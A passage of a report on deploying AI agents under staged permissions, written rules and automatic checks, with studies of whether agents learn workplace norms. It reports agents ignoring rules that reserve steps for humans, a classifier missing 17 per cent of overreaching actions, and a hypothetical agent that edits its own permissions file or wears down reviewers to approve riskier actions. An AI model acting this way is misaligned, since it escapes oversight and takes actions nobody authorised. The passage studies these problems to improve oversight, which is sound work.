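### Impatience and habit

Stages protect the office only if people take them seriously, and there are several reasons to expect they won't. A manager who is paying clerks to check every payment wants the checking to end. Trengo's trial adds to the pressure because the AI stops drafting after 30 days, and the customer must then turn on full automation, ask for more time or do without. That at least requires a choice, whereas Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, can send a draft because nobody answered within a time limit. In *Live testing Fin with your team or customer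 segments*, Sher tells managers to treat this as a sign that nobody is watching and to fix it before anything else. IMDA recommends the opposite default, in which the system refuses an action if it can't reach a supervisor.

Reviewers may stop checking carefully. Sher advises that when a team approves almost everything, the company should lower the threshold so that Fin answers those conversations itself. IMDA warns that when reviewers seldom reject or change anything, they may be approving without looking. Both could apply to the same team, because a correction rate of 1 per cent can result from a good agent or from bored reviewers. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness in their own conditions for promotion. Feng and colleagues add that an agent with aims of its own might exploit reviewers' boredom by gradually getting them to approve riskier actions.

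Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors to test the reviewers. Suppose that clerks corrected 16 of the agent's 400 payments last month, a rate of 4 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent limit. During the same month, the office slipped in 20 payments that it knew to be wrong, and the clerks caught 10. If they catch half of the agent's real errors too, its true error rate is about 8 per cent and it shouldn't be promoted. With only 20 planted errors the estimate is rough, but even a generous reading of the clerks' catch rate puts the agent above the limit. (The software has to stop any planted payment that the clerks miss.)

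IMDA suggests recording how long reviewers take over each approval, since a very short time may indicate fatigue, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A company can require a written reason for high-risk actions. It can also ask for fewer approvals so that reviewers have time to read them. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, reading a file needs no approval, while permission to edit files expires after one session. Expiry also helps against impatience, because the agent loses its authority unless someone renews it.

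Some hosts are slow to grant full autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run large computations, with levels called assist, approve and autopilot. The developers have not moved any type of action to autopilot. The agents may edit files in the user's working folders, but they must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. Otherwise, an agent could raise its own level by changing the file that holds its permissions.

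Planted errors are a useful test of reviewers only if they resemble the agent's real errors. A clerk who spots every wrong total may still approve a direct payment to Calder if she doesn't know the custom against it, so whoever plants the errors has to know that custom. If only Ruth and one or two older colleagues know it, the reviewers could catch all 20 planted errors and still pass every Calder payment the agent drafts.

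## The case for starting at once with written rules and automatic checks

If only Ruth and one or two colleagues know the custom about Calder invoices, one of them can write it down in one line. An agent that reads that line on its first morning doesn't need to spend six weeks observing the office to learn it. On this view, the operator should collect the office's rules in a file, set up software that checks each action before it takes effect, and put the agent to work the same day.

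The argument is strongest for agents that read quickly and do what they are told. A new clerk needs months to absorb what an agent can read before it touches an invoice. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, had language models split the instructions of about 6,000 software projects into 341,852 statements and classify each one. The job cost about $196, or a dollar for every 1,700 statements. At anything like that price, two years of office mail costs the wholesaler almost nothing to read, while a month in which the agent only watches costs a month of its work. (Fast reading can still be poor reading. When Zarzycki classified 60 of the statements by hand, he and the models agreed on the subject area only about half the time.)

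### Instruction files

Programmers already give coding agents written rules in an *instruction file*, a plain text file in a software project that the agent loads at the start of each session. It is usually named AGENTS.md, which many agents read, or CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code reads. Zarzycki explains that human contributors learn a project's norms when others review their work, but agents often start without that history, so projects write the norms down for them. In October 2026, 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular, active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had such a file. The median project's instructions ran to 818 words. Typical rules set the format for describing a change, or the tests an agent must run before it says the work is finished.

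Many of these rules are as local as the Calder custom. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, collected 823 mandatory policies from 12 projects and found that only 12 of them resembled a policy in another project. Django and Flask are both toolkits for building websites, but Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a change, while Flask forbids one. An agent can't work out from general principles which rule applies, but it can read the rule in one line of a file.

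The files don't seem to make agents better at the work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without them. The files made no significant difference to how many tasks the agents solved, and they raised costs by more than 20 per cent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs. This weakens the case for starting at once only slightly, because Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend the files for unusual local practices, which a newcomer doesn't know. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the files did help in one of Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, after the researchers had removed the projects' other documentation. An office with a thin handbook is probably closer to that situation.

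### Whether agents obey the file

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed the instructions in these files. Later studies are less encouraging. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues wrote scripts to check 2,053 instructions against changes that agents had made in real projects. Average compliance was 59.8 per cent. Agents always followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions and never followed 37.3 per cent. These figures are rough because the median instruction applied to only three changes, and 27 of the 94 scripts that an author inspected didn't correctly test the intended behaviour.

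Sometimes the agent hasn't read the rule. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents software bugs to fix in projects with policies on AI contributions. When the policy wasn't in a file that loads automatically, the agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs. Dang and colleagues put all of a project's policies into one file and told agents to read it. The agents opened it in 91.6 per cent of runs, but compliance rose only from about 57 to 66 per cent. An operator should therefore put the rules where the agent will see them, but still expect breaches.

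Yang and colleagues also found that compliance depended on what a rule required. When a checker identified the clause an agent had broken, the agent usually ran the tests it had skipped. But when the feedback cited a project's ban on AI contributions and included a request to withdraw, the most compliant agent withdrew in 7 of 30 runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Compliance was about as low for rules that reserved a step for a human. After the same kind of feedback, one agent complied in 3 of 9 runs and the other three agents never did. There were few of these tests, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, the rule about Calder is of this kind, because it requires the agent to stop and leave the next step to Ruth.

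Written rules can also conflict. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a rules file that required agents to do exactly what the task specified, and also to add a safeguard against handling the same request twice, which the tasks hadn't specified. Three agents left the safeguard out. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, added it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. An agent could settle such conflicts better if it knew what each rule was for, but Zarzycki found that 74 per cent of directives give no reason. If the wholesaler's file omits the reason for the Calder custom, the agent can't judge what to do when the invoice is due and Ruth is on holiday.

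The operator can enforce the most important rules in software instead of relying on the agent to obey them. In its documentation, Anthropic describes instruction files as context for the model, and recommends a *hook*, a small program that runs before an action, to block anything that must be stopped regardless of what the model decides. The wholesaler could likewise have its payment software hold every Calder invoice until Ruth releases it. The hold would work even if the agent forgot or misread the rule.

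### How an automatic check works

A hook covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. For the others, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic has since built a check that can answer in the user's place, which it calls *auto mode*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. The agent proposes an action. If the action only reads something, or edits a file inside the project, it goes ahead.
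2. A second model, the *classifier*, examines most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case and decides again.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

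The default settings include more than twenty rules that block actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or skipping the review of shared systems. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to cancel a job. The agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, though it might have belonged to someone else.

Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them. The check also let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent.

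A check designed this way would probably miss the Calder payment for the same reason. The classifier would look at the payment because money is leaving the firm. But the office manager has told the agent to pay invoices that match their orders, this one does, and none of the default rules concern Ruth.

### Approval fatigue and the move to auto mode

Auto mode began as an option, but on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, it began extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, which hands approvals to a separate reviewer agent.

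The reason for the change was *approval fatigue*, people's tendency to stop reading requests when they get too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. That proves little by itself, since most of the requests were probably harmless. However, the same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they were not approving everything. Other users avoided the requests altogether, starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips them.

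To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic planted errors, much as Weber and Taneja recommend. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six that it had let through. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

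Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing at stake because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. People guarding their own code might do better, as might a clerk who checks 20 payments a day and never reaches fifty in one sitting. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so wide that more careful reviewers would probably narrow it without closing it.

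There is also some evidence from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, a model classified 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode as involving serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research, an outside safety firm, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

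None of these tests measured local customs. Anthropic aimed the classifier at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The wholesaler can therefore use the 89 per cent as a rough guide to how often such a check would stop an agent from deleting the supplier records, but not to how often it would stop a payment that only Ruth would object to.

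The company has estimated how much the old requests slowed work. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Keener users may have adopted it first, so some of that difference probably isn't due to the mode.

### How users extend their trust

Many users had already stopped approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. (Some of the rise may come from distrustful users who gave up before their 750th session.)

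Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and the point where it stops. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that a legal requirement to approve every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

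The study also suggests that agents could do more on their own than users let them, a gap Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the very longest turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

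All this supports giving agents more freedom in software, but it is weaker support for starting at once elsewhere. These users extended their trust over hundreds of sessions, which is closer to staged permissions than to starting at once, though there were no written conditions for promotion. They could also run the code to see whether it worked, while an accounts office has no comparable test for whether Ruth has seen an invoice. Anthropic says it is an open question whether other fields will follow the same path, and that the effort of checking an agent's work could slow the growth of trust in law, medicine or finance.

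### When waiting stops paying

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how long an agent should watch. Suppose the office has a hidden rule with probability 0.3. If it does, each case the agent watches has a 0.05 probability of revealing it. Breaking the rule causes a total loss of 100 units, including any repeats before somebody objects, and each case spent waiting causes a loss of 1 unit. Once the agent learns the rule, it starts work and obeys it.

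Imagine 1,000 such offices. The rule exists in 300 of them, and the first case reveals it in 15. That leaves 985 offices where nothing has happened, and 285 of them have the rule, so its probability falls from 30 to 28.9 per cent. After n uneventful cases, the probability is

p = 0.3 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.7).

Watching one more case reveals the rule with probability 0.05p. Finding the rule saves 100, so watching the case is worth 5p on average. The agent should keep watching while 5p is greater than the 1 lost by watching each case, which is true when p is above 20 per cent.

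| Uneventful cases so far | Probability of a rule | Value of watching one more, if a breach costs 100 | Value if a breach costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1.50 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 24.9% | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 20.4% | 1.02 | 10.2 |
| 11 | 19.6% | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| 59 | 2.04% | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 60 | 1.94% | 0.10 | 0.97 |

Watching is therefore worthwhile for 11 uneventful cases if the loss from a breach is 100, and for 60 if the loss is 1,000. After that, the agent starts work even though the rule may still exist.

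Watching first helps only slightly if a breach means a loss of 100. An agent that starts at once loses 30 on average (0.3 × 100), while one that watches for up to 11 cases loses about 27, counting both the waiting and the breaches it still commits. If a breach means a loss of 1,000, the averages are 300 for starting at once and about 62 for watching, so the observation period is well worth having.

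Small changes in the numbers can also remove the reason to watch. If the probability of a rule were 0.15, or a breach cost 50, watching the first case would be worth only 0.75 and the agent should start immediately. An outside firm that pays for all the delay but only half the damage would choose to start immediately even when the office as a whole would gain from watching.

Customs that rarely come up are even less worth waiting for. Calder sends two of every 400 invoices, so even if both revealed the custom, a randomly chosen invoice would have only a 0.005 probability of revealing it. Watching would then be worthwhile only if a breach were more than about 667 times as bad as waiting for one invoice.

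An automatic check shortens the wait if it covers the rule. Suppose a breach would cause a loss of 1,000, the check stops 89 per cent of breaches, and a blocked action causes no loss. The expected loss from an attempted breach drops to 110, and watching is worthwhile for 13 cases instead of 60. If the check doesn't cover the rule, watching is still worthwhile for 60 cases. Reading the archive can also replace live watching, but only where the records would show the rule.

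### Rules that nobody has written

A file compiled from the handbook won't contain Ruth's custom, but an operator could also ask each member of staff what a new clerk might do to annoy them. This takes a morning in a small office and would probably reveal the Calder custom. But people forget to mention what they do without thinking, and an outside firm may talk only to the office manager.

Some unwritten rules have left traces in writing. Dang and colleagues describe two sets of tests, SWE-Gate and SWE-SHIELD, which draw on 303 and 1,787 rules respectively. These rules were projects' implicit standards, extracted from old discussions of proposed changes. An operator could extract rules from office mail in the same way before the agent starts. This should work well for programmers, who argue about each other's work in writing, and badly for colleagues who settle things in person.

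Other rules get into the file after somebody breaks them. Zarzycki found that projects had edited 81.8 per cent of their instruction sets since creating them. Claude Code also writes notes for itself from users' corrections and loads them in later sessions. The file improves with use, but the office suffers the first breach of each missing rule. That is reasonable if the breach is an awkward email but very bad if it is a fraudulent change of bank details.

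People also can't state some norms, such as how bluntly to chase a late reply, precisely enough for software to check them. Even the rules that programmers write down are often hard to check. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 instructions from project files and judged that at most 44 per cent were explicit, told the agent to do something concrete, and left evidence in the resulting files. "Run the linter", an order to use a program that looks for faults in code, is clear, but the finished files don't show whether the agent obeyed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that a missed instruction may go unnoticed unless other tools check for it.

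The file and the check can also miss the same custom. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier in auto mode takes its local rules from the instruction file and the settings, so it can't enforce a custom that nobody entered in either. If nobody asks Ruth before the agent starts, the agent will pay the first Calder invoice and the check will let the payment through, though Ruth can add the missing line that afternoon.

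## Whether current agents can learn norms by watching

If nobody writes down the Calder custom, an agent has to work it out from what people do and how they react. Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested whether language models can do this, using invented norms that no model could have learned in training. The best model succeeded a little more than half the time. Models learned more from breaking norms themselves than from anything they saw others do, and weaker models copied habits that no norm required.

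### Fifty hidden norms

NormGym, the simulated community that Li and colleagues built, is a café laid out on a grid. Six to ten figures walk around it on errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door. A model controls one figure, the newcomer, and simple programs control the rest. Each run has one hidden norm out of fifty. One norm allows figures to leave only by the left door, another lets them move only on even-numbered turns, and others fix the shape of the queue or reserve seats for figures with a certain shirt colour. Figures can break the norm, but any that do are marked with a red cross that everyone can see for one turn.

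The newcomer has 200 turns to learn the norm. On each turn it sees the room, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess. It then uses its last guess, which it can no longer revise, in six tests, three in the same café and three in a different place, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues made the shortest route in every test break the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm can't comply by luck. A test counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes its errand and never breaks the norm.

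| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The errands themselves were easy for the best model, Opus 5, which scored 95.7 per cent when breaches weren't counted. GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not having that information. This is good evidence for writing down every norm that can be written down, since one sentence helped the model more than 200 turns of experience did.

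The averages combine very different results for different kinds of norm. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 69.4 per cent of café tests on norms about where people may go, but in only 20.8 per cent of those about queues. Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7 per cent of the queue tests but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on norms about sharing seats and space. An agent that quickly learns one kind of custom in an office may therefore be slow to learn another.

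The human figure shows that people can learn most of these norms, but not that a typical person would beat Opus 5, because Li and colleagues reported only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people tried each one. If every attempt were independent and either succeeded or failed outright, people who succeeded 41 per cent of the time would produce a best-of-four score of 88.

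Li and colleagues also trained simpler programs by trial and error, with a million turns of practice on each norm. These programs learned the errands almost perfectly when breaches and collisions carried no penalty. With penalties, they stood still for more than half of their turns in the café tests, and for the whole of about a fifth of those tests. They succeeded in 8 to 13 per cent of tests. An agent left to learn by acting may likewise learn not to do its job, because doing nothing avoids every sanction.

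### What the models learned from others

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 turns and then mostly stopped improving, even though the newcomers kept breaking the norm and getting red crosses, which provided more evidence. Giving these models four times as long added little, so in an office, a second month of watching may not teach an agent what it missed in the first.

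The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own breaches, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after conduct that nobody sanctioned. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that people must not move within six cells of anyone from another group, and it kept this rule from turn 40 to turn 96. During that time it saw other figures make 173 such moves without receiving a red cross. Sanctions in NormGym are immediate and certain, so a single unpunished move should have refuted the rule. The model revised it only after receiving a red cross itself.

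Watching first has a serious problem if the agent ignores conduct that goes unpunished, because that is most of what it sees. An agent that wrongly believes the office bans payments before lunch will see clerks make such payments every week. If it ignores them, it can keep the false belief for as long as it watches.

However, the experiment may exaggerate the difference between first-hand and second-hand evidence. Each model received a written memory of its last ten turns, plus up to five older turns in which it had been sanctioned. The memory recorded whether the newcomer had received a red cross, but not whether anyone else had. Other figures' red crosses appeared only in the picture of the current turn, so the model had to notice them there and remember to mention them in its reasoning.

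The memory can't fully explain the 173 moves. They came at about three per turn, so the last ten turns contained about thirty, and each new picture showed more of them with no red cross. But a model with a proper log of who did what, and who objected, might learn a good deal more from watching than these did. Such a log would be easy to add, and any office that gives an agent an observation period should probably keep one.

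Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms with several kinds of exercise. The most successful version combined choosing permitted moves with judging whether other figures' moves broke a norm. It raised the model's success rate on the 17 norms left out of training from zero to 13.7 per cent.

The same training made the model much better at the exercises. It judged 83.6 per cent of other figures' moves correctly under unfamiliar norms, while the untrained model did barely better than chance. Yet in the full game, it still hardly changed its guess after seeing what others did. It had learned to interpret others' behaviour when asked, but did not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues trained only this one small model, so larger models might respond better.

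### Watching a debate, then joining it

Wynn and colleagues studied conversation instead of movement. In their experiment, three models discuss difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Two of them already follow the group's norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message or writing the made-up word "plok" in place of "therefore". The third, the small model Gemma 3 4B, is the newcomer. If its latest message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer. If not, they reply only "No response", and the newcomer has to guess why.

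There are 48 norms, and the newcomer meets one at a time over 50 questions. It watches at first and takes part more and more as the questions go by:

1. On the first question, the newcomer only watches the others, except in the final round, when it always takes part.
2. Before each later round, a random draw decides whether it watches or takes part.
3. The chance of watching falls quickly over the early questions and reaches zero by the last one.

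Wynn and colleagues chose this schedule because they expect real newcomers to get only a few chances to observe before they have to join in. They also tried a schedule in which the chance of watching fell at a steady rate, and the main results were similar. Since every version of the newcomer started by watching, the experiment can't show whether watching first helped.

The simplest newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates. It almost never learned the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Its exam accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory isn't enough and that an agent needs a separate component for working out norms.

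A simpler explanation is that the memory-only newcomer may have failed partly because its instructions never mentioned a norm. They told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage. A person who got "No response" under those instructions might also try being friendlier before trying a lightning bolt. In NormGym, by contrast, the prompt told the model that a norm might apply and that its goal was to infer it. An operator can fix the omission by adding one sentence that tells the agent to look for the office's unwritten customs.

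### Four ways of adding a norm-learner

Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a *normative module*, a second model that studies past debates and edits the newcomer's messages before they go out. They built four versions:

- *Direct Edit* shows the second model some transcripts and asks it to make the message consistent with them. It never states a rule.
- *Infer + Edit* first asks for the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to follow it.
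- *Contrastive* compares the insiders' messages with messages from the newcomer that the others rejected, and looks for what separates them.
- *Theory of Mind* also keeps an estimate of what each insider believes the norm to be and how strongly that insider enforces it.

Direct Edit followed the norm most often, about 61 per cent of the time on average. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models, but 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. A weak model that writes down the wrong rule will then apply it, while one that imitates the transcripts may get the right result without understanding the rule.

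Some of the results look like luck. Direct Edit, running on Qwen3 8B, followed the norm of starting each message with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but followed the equally simple norm of starting with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time. Both words are nonsense. If such a small change matters this much, a model's success with one custom is a poor guide to how it will do with the next, at least for models of this size.

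### Copying everything

In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual insiders habits unrelated to the norm. One might always use a star symbol, while another kept using the word "side". The insiders didn't mind if the newcomer did neither. The researchers tested whether the newcomer would learn only the norm or also copy the habits, which is called over-imitation.

Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified it correctly, but the rule it wrote also required stars, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". It gave purposes for some of these, such as using stars for secondary points in lists. In another run, the Contrastive module wrote down a habit instead of the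 norm.

When copying carries no penalty, including every feature of the insiders' messages is a reasonable strategy, because the message will always contain the required feature and the insiders will always accept it. But a newcomer that always includes the star won't find out whether they would have answered without it.

Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the insiders long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or working through the alphabet in alliterative sentences. A sonnet takes up more than half of the 200 words, so a newcomer that copies one has little room left for the exam question. A sensible newcomer would drop long habits like the sonnet and keep short ones like the lightning bolt.

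Most did not. Gemma 4 31B had done best before, but its exam accuracy and its compliance with the norm both fell by more than half, whichever module it used. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with experiments on preschool children, who copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback.

Part of this result may come from the design of Direct Edit, which instructs the model to match the communication patterns in the transcripts. A model that adds a sonnet is therefore following its instructions. Theory of Mind has stricter instructions to look for something present in every insider's message and absent from the newcomer's, which should rule out one insider's private habit. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, which take account of sanctions, copied less than Infer + Edit but still copied a good deal. Wynn and colleagues also pooled the insiders' messages without naming who wrote each one,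 which must have made it harder to recognise that a habit belonged to only one person. An office can avoid this problem by keeping names in the records the agent reads.

### Whether stronger models copy too

NormGym's results on imitation are more encouraging. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other figures an irrelevant habit. In some runs they all left by the same door, and in others they paused after every step. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms.

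The model's performance fell on the other two. In one, the norm banned the bottom door and the figures habitually paused. The model inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses, and missed the rule about the door. It never mistook the habit itself for the norm, but the habit could still lead it to infer the wrong norm.

A stronger model is one likely reason for the difference between the two studies, but there are others. Li and colleagues used only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, where it was least likely to be confused. Copying also slowed the newcomer in NormGym from the start, because it meant pausing after every step. Finally, Wynn and colleagues recorded every copied habit, whereas a newcomer in NormGym's tests still gets full marks if it copies a harmless habit but finishes its errand without a breach.

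Stronger models also invent rules. Li and colleagues split the models' final guesses into separate rules and used another model to label them. Of Opus 5's rules, 43 per cent were neither part of the norm nor implied by it, and another 29 per cent only repeated the task instructions. In one run, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit and several areas to keep clear of, none of which were part of the norm. The Bayesian newcomer in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard, a completely different kind of program, had the same weakness.

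An accounts agent with this weakness would take Calder invoices to Ruth, but it might also refuse to pay anyone before lunch and copy the office manager into every message because one clerk does. Nobody would think to correct these habits, since they wouldn't break any norm. This is another reason to have colleagues check a list of the customs the agent has inferred.

The best current models probably won't mistake an obvious habit for the norm, but they may infer several false rules along with the right one. Offices shouldn't ask small models to learn their customs by imitation.

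### Tests with workplace records

Both experiments used arbitrary norms so that general knowledge would not help. Workplaces have more norms that make sense, and they keep records. Several other tests from 2026 are closer to workplace conditions.

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that, as in an observation period, could read a simulated company's sales records, support tickets, recorded calls and documents but not change them. The agents had to answer questions that depended on facts no document stated. In one case, the contract record showed that a customer was owed no credit for poor service, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points off for every month with an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen. The agent had to find that remark among the customer's 23 calls and then count the tickets to reach the right answer, fifteen.

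The researchers tested six models, each with two different sets of tools, on eight such questions. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, got 18 of its 24 attempts right. One question required agents to infer a method from an old report, which listed a salesperson's deals and the amount counted for each but didn't explain how the company arrived at the amounts. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra worked out the method and applied it correctly to the current records in all 12 of their attempts, while the other four models never did.

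All the models did badly when only a small sign showed which record counted. In one question, a customer had received three renewal offers and signed one. No record identified the signed offer, but only one was still valid on the day of signing. In another, the company had two lists of planned work, and one was no longer being updated. The agents were right in 1 of 72 attempts across these two questions. The strongest agents also searched less on these questions than on any others, and they never said they didn't know. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that an agent finds a plausible value in the obvious place and stops looking.

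The extra day that Calder invoices take is a small sign of the same kind, and an agent could miss it just as easily. The accounts agent would also have a harder job than the agents in this test, because those agents each had a question that pointed to a particular customer or deal, and the accounts agent has no question pointing it to Calder.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, had more success by controlling how the model looks. Their system, RepoNorm, studies a software project before an agent starts any task there, and writes a set of notes on its norms. It collects the written rules from guides and settings. For the unwritten ones, it goes through these steps:

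1. A model reads parts of the code and proposes a rule that might explain what they have in common.
2. An ordinary program lists all the code that the rule ought to cover.
3. The system inspects that code, or a sample of it, and sorts it into cases that support the rule, cases that contradict it and cases where the rule doesn't apply.
4. If there are contradictions, the model may narrow the rule once, and the system checks it again.
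5. A final check compares the rule with the other evidence and consults the project's history if a question remains.

Several functions in Jinja, a toolkit for generating text from templates, return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list. From these, the model generated the rule that every function that reduces a list to one value should do the same. The check found five that did, but adding up an empty list gave zero and joining one gave empty text. The model then narrowed the rule to functions that pick one item from a list, which fit the five cases.

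GPT-5.6 Sol needed a procedure like this in NormGym. If a program had listed every move within six cells of someone from another group, the model would have had to account for 173 counterexamples to its rule. RepoNorm's check doesn't depend on the model deciding to look for evidence against its own rule.

The notes improved compliance moderately. In 121 coding tasks with three models, compliance with the projects' norms was 7 to 11 per cent higher, in relative terms, with the notes than without them. The relative increase was 32 to 45 per cent for obligations that have little to do with whether the code works, such as recording a change in the project's log. Without the notes, one agent's change to Jinja passed all 171 functional tests but left out the log entry that the project requires. In a sample of the norms that RepoNorm accepted, 86 per cent were correct.

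*Learning to Commit* (2026) similarly has an agent study a project's past changes before it writes any code. The paper reports that maintainers of complex projects often reject working AI-written code because it feels "alien" to them.

These results are the best sign so far that current agents can learn local norms without acting first. But they come from software projects, which keep records of nearly everything, including the changes that reviewers rejected. An accounts office could run the same kind of check on its payment log. The check would show that the Calder invoices are exceptions to the rule "pay matching invoices the same day", but not why.

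Acting doesn't guarantee learning either. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) put agents through two days as trainees in a simulated company. The second day had the same kinds of task as the first, with different details. Overnight, each agent found out which steps it had missed and wrote lessons for itself. The average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 with GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.33 with DeepSeek-R1. The agents often failed at a different step on the second day, so the lessons from the first day didn't help or misled them.

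Hints from a person, however, raised GPT-4o's score on a set of hard tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. Both models are old, and newer ones may well draw better lessons. Still, the result agrees with NormGym, where GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better with a plain explanation than with experience.

### Comparing watching with acting

None of these studies compares an agent that watches first with one that acts immediately. Every newcomer in NormGym acts from its first turn, and every newcomer in the debates follows a schedule that mixes watching and acting. Li and colleagues found that models learn most from their own breaches, but they compared events within the same run. A newcomer that couldn't act might pay more attention to other people, or it might learn even less.

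NormGym would need only small changes to test this. The newcomers would fall into four groups, all using the same model and facing the same norms:

| Group | Before it may act | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | Nothing | Gives the baseline |
| Watch residents | Watches the café for 100 turns | Tests an ordinary observation period |
| Watch a newcomer | Watches a recording of an act-at-once agent's first 100 turns | Tests whether a newcomer's mistakes teach as much second-hand |
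| Told the norm | Reads the norm | Shows how well the model could do |

Every agent should then act for the same number of turns, say 200. Otherwise, an agent that watches for 100 turns and acts for 100 will commit fewer breaches than one that acts for 200, even if it has learned nothing. The main measure would be the number of breaches over those 200 turns, along with the number of errands completed, so that an agent can't score well by doing nothing.

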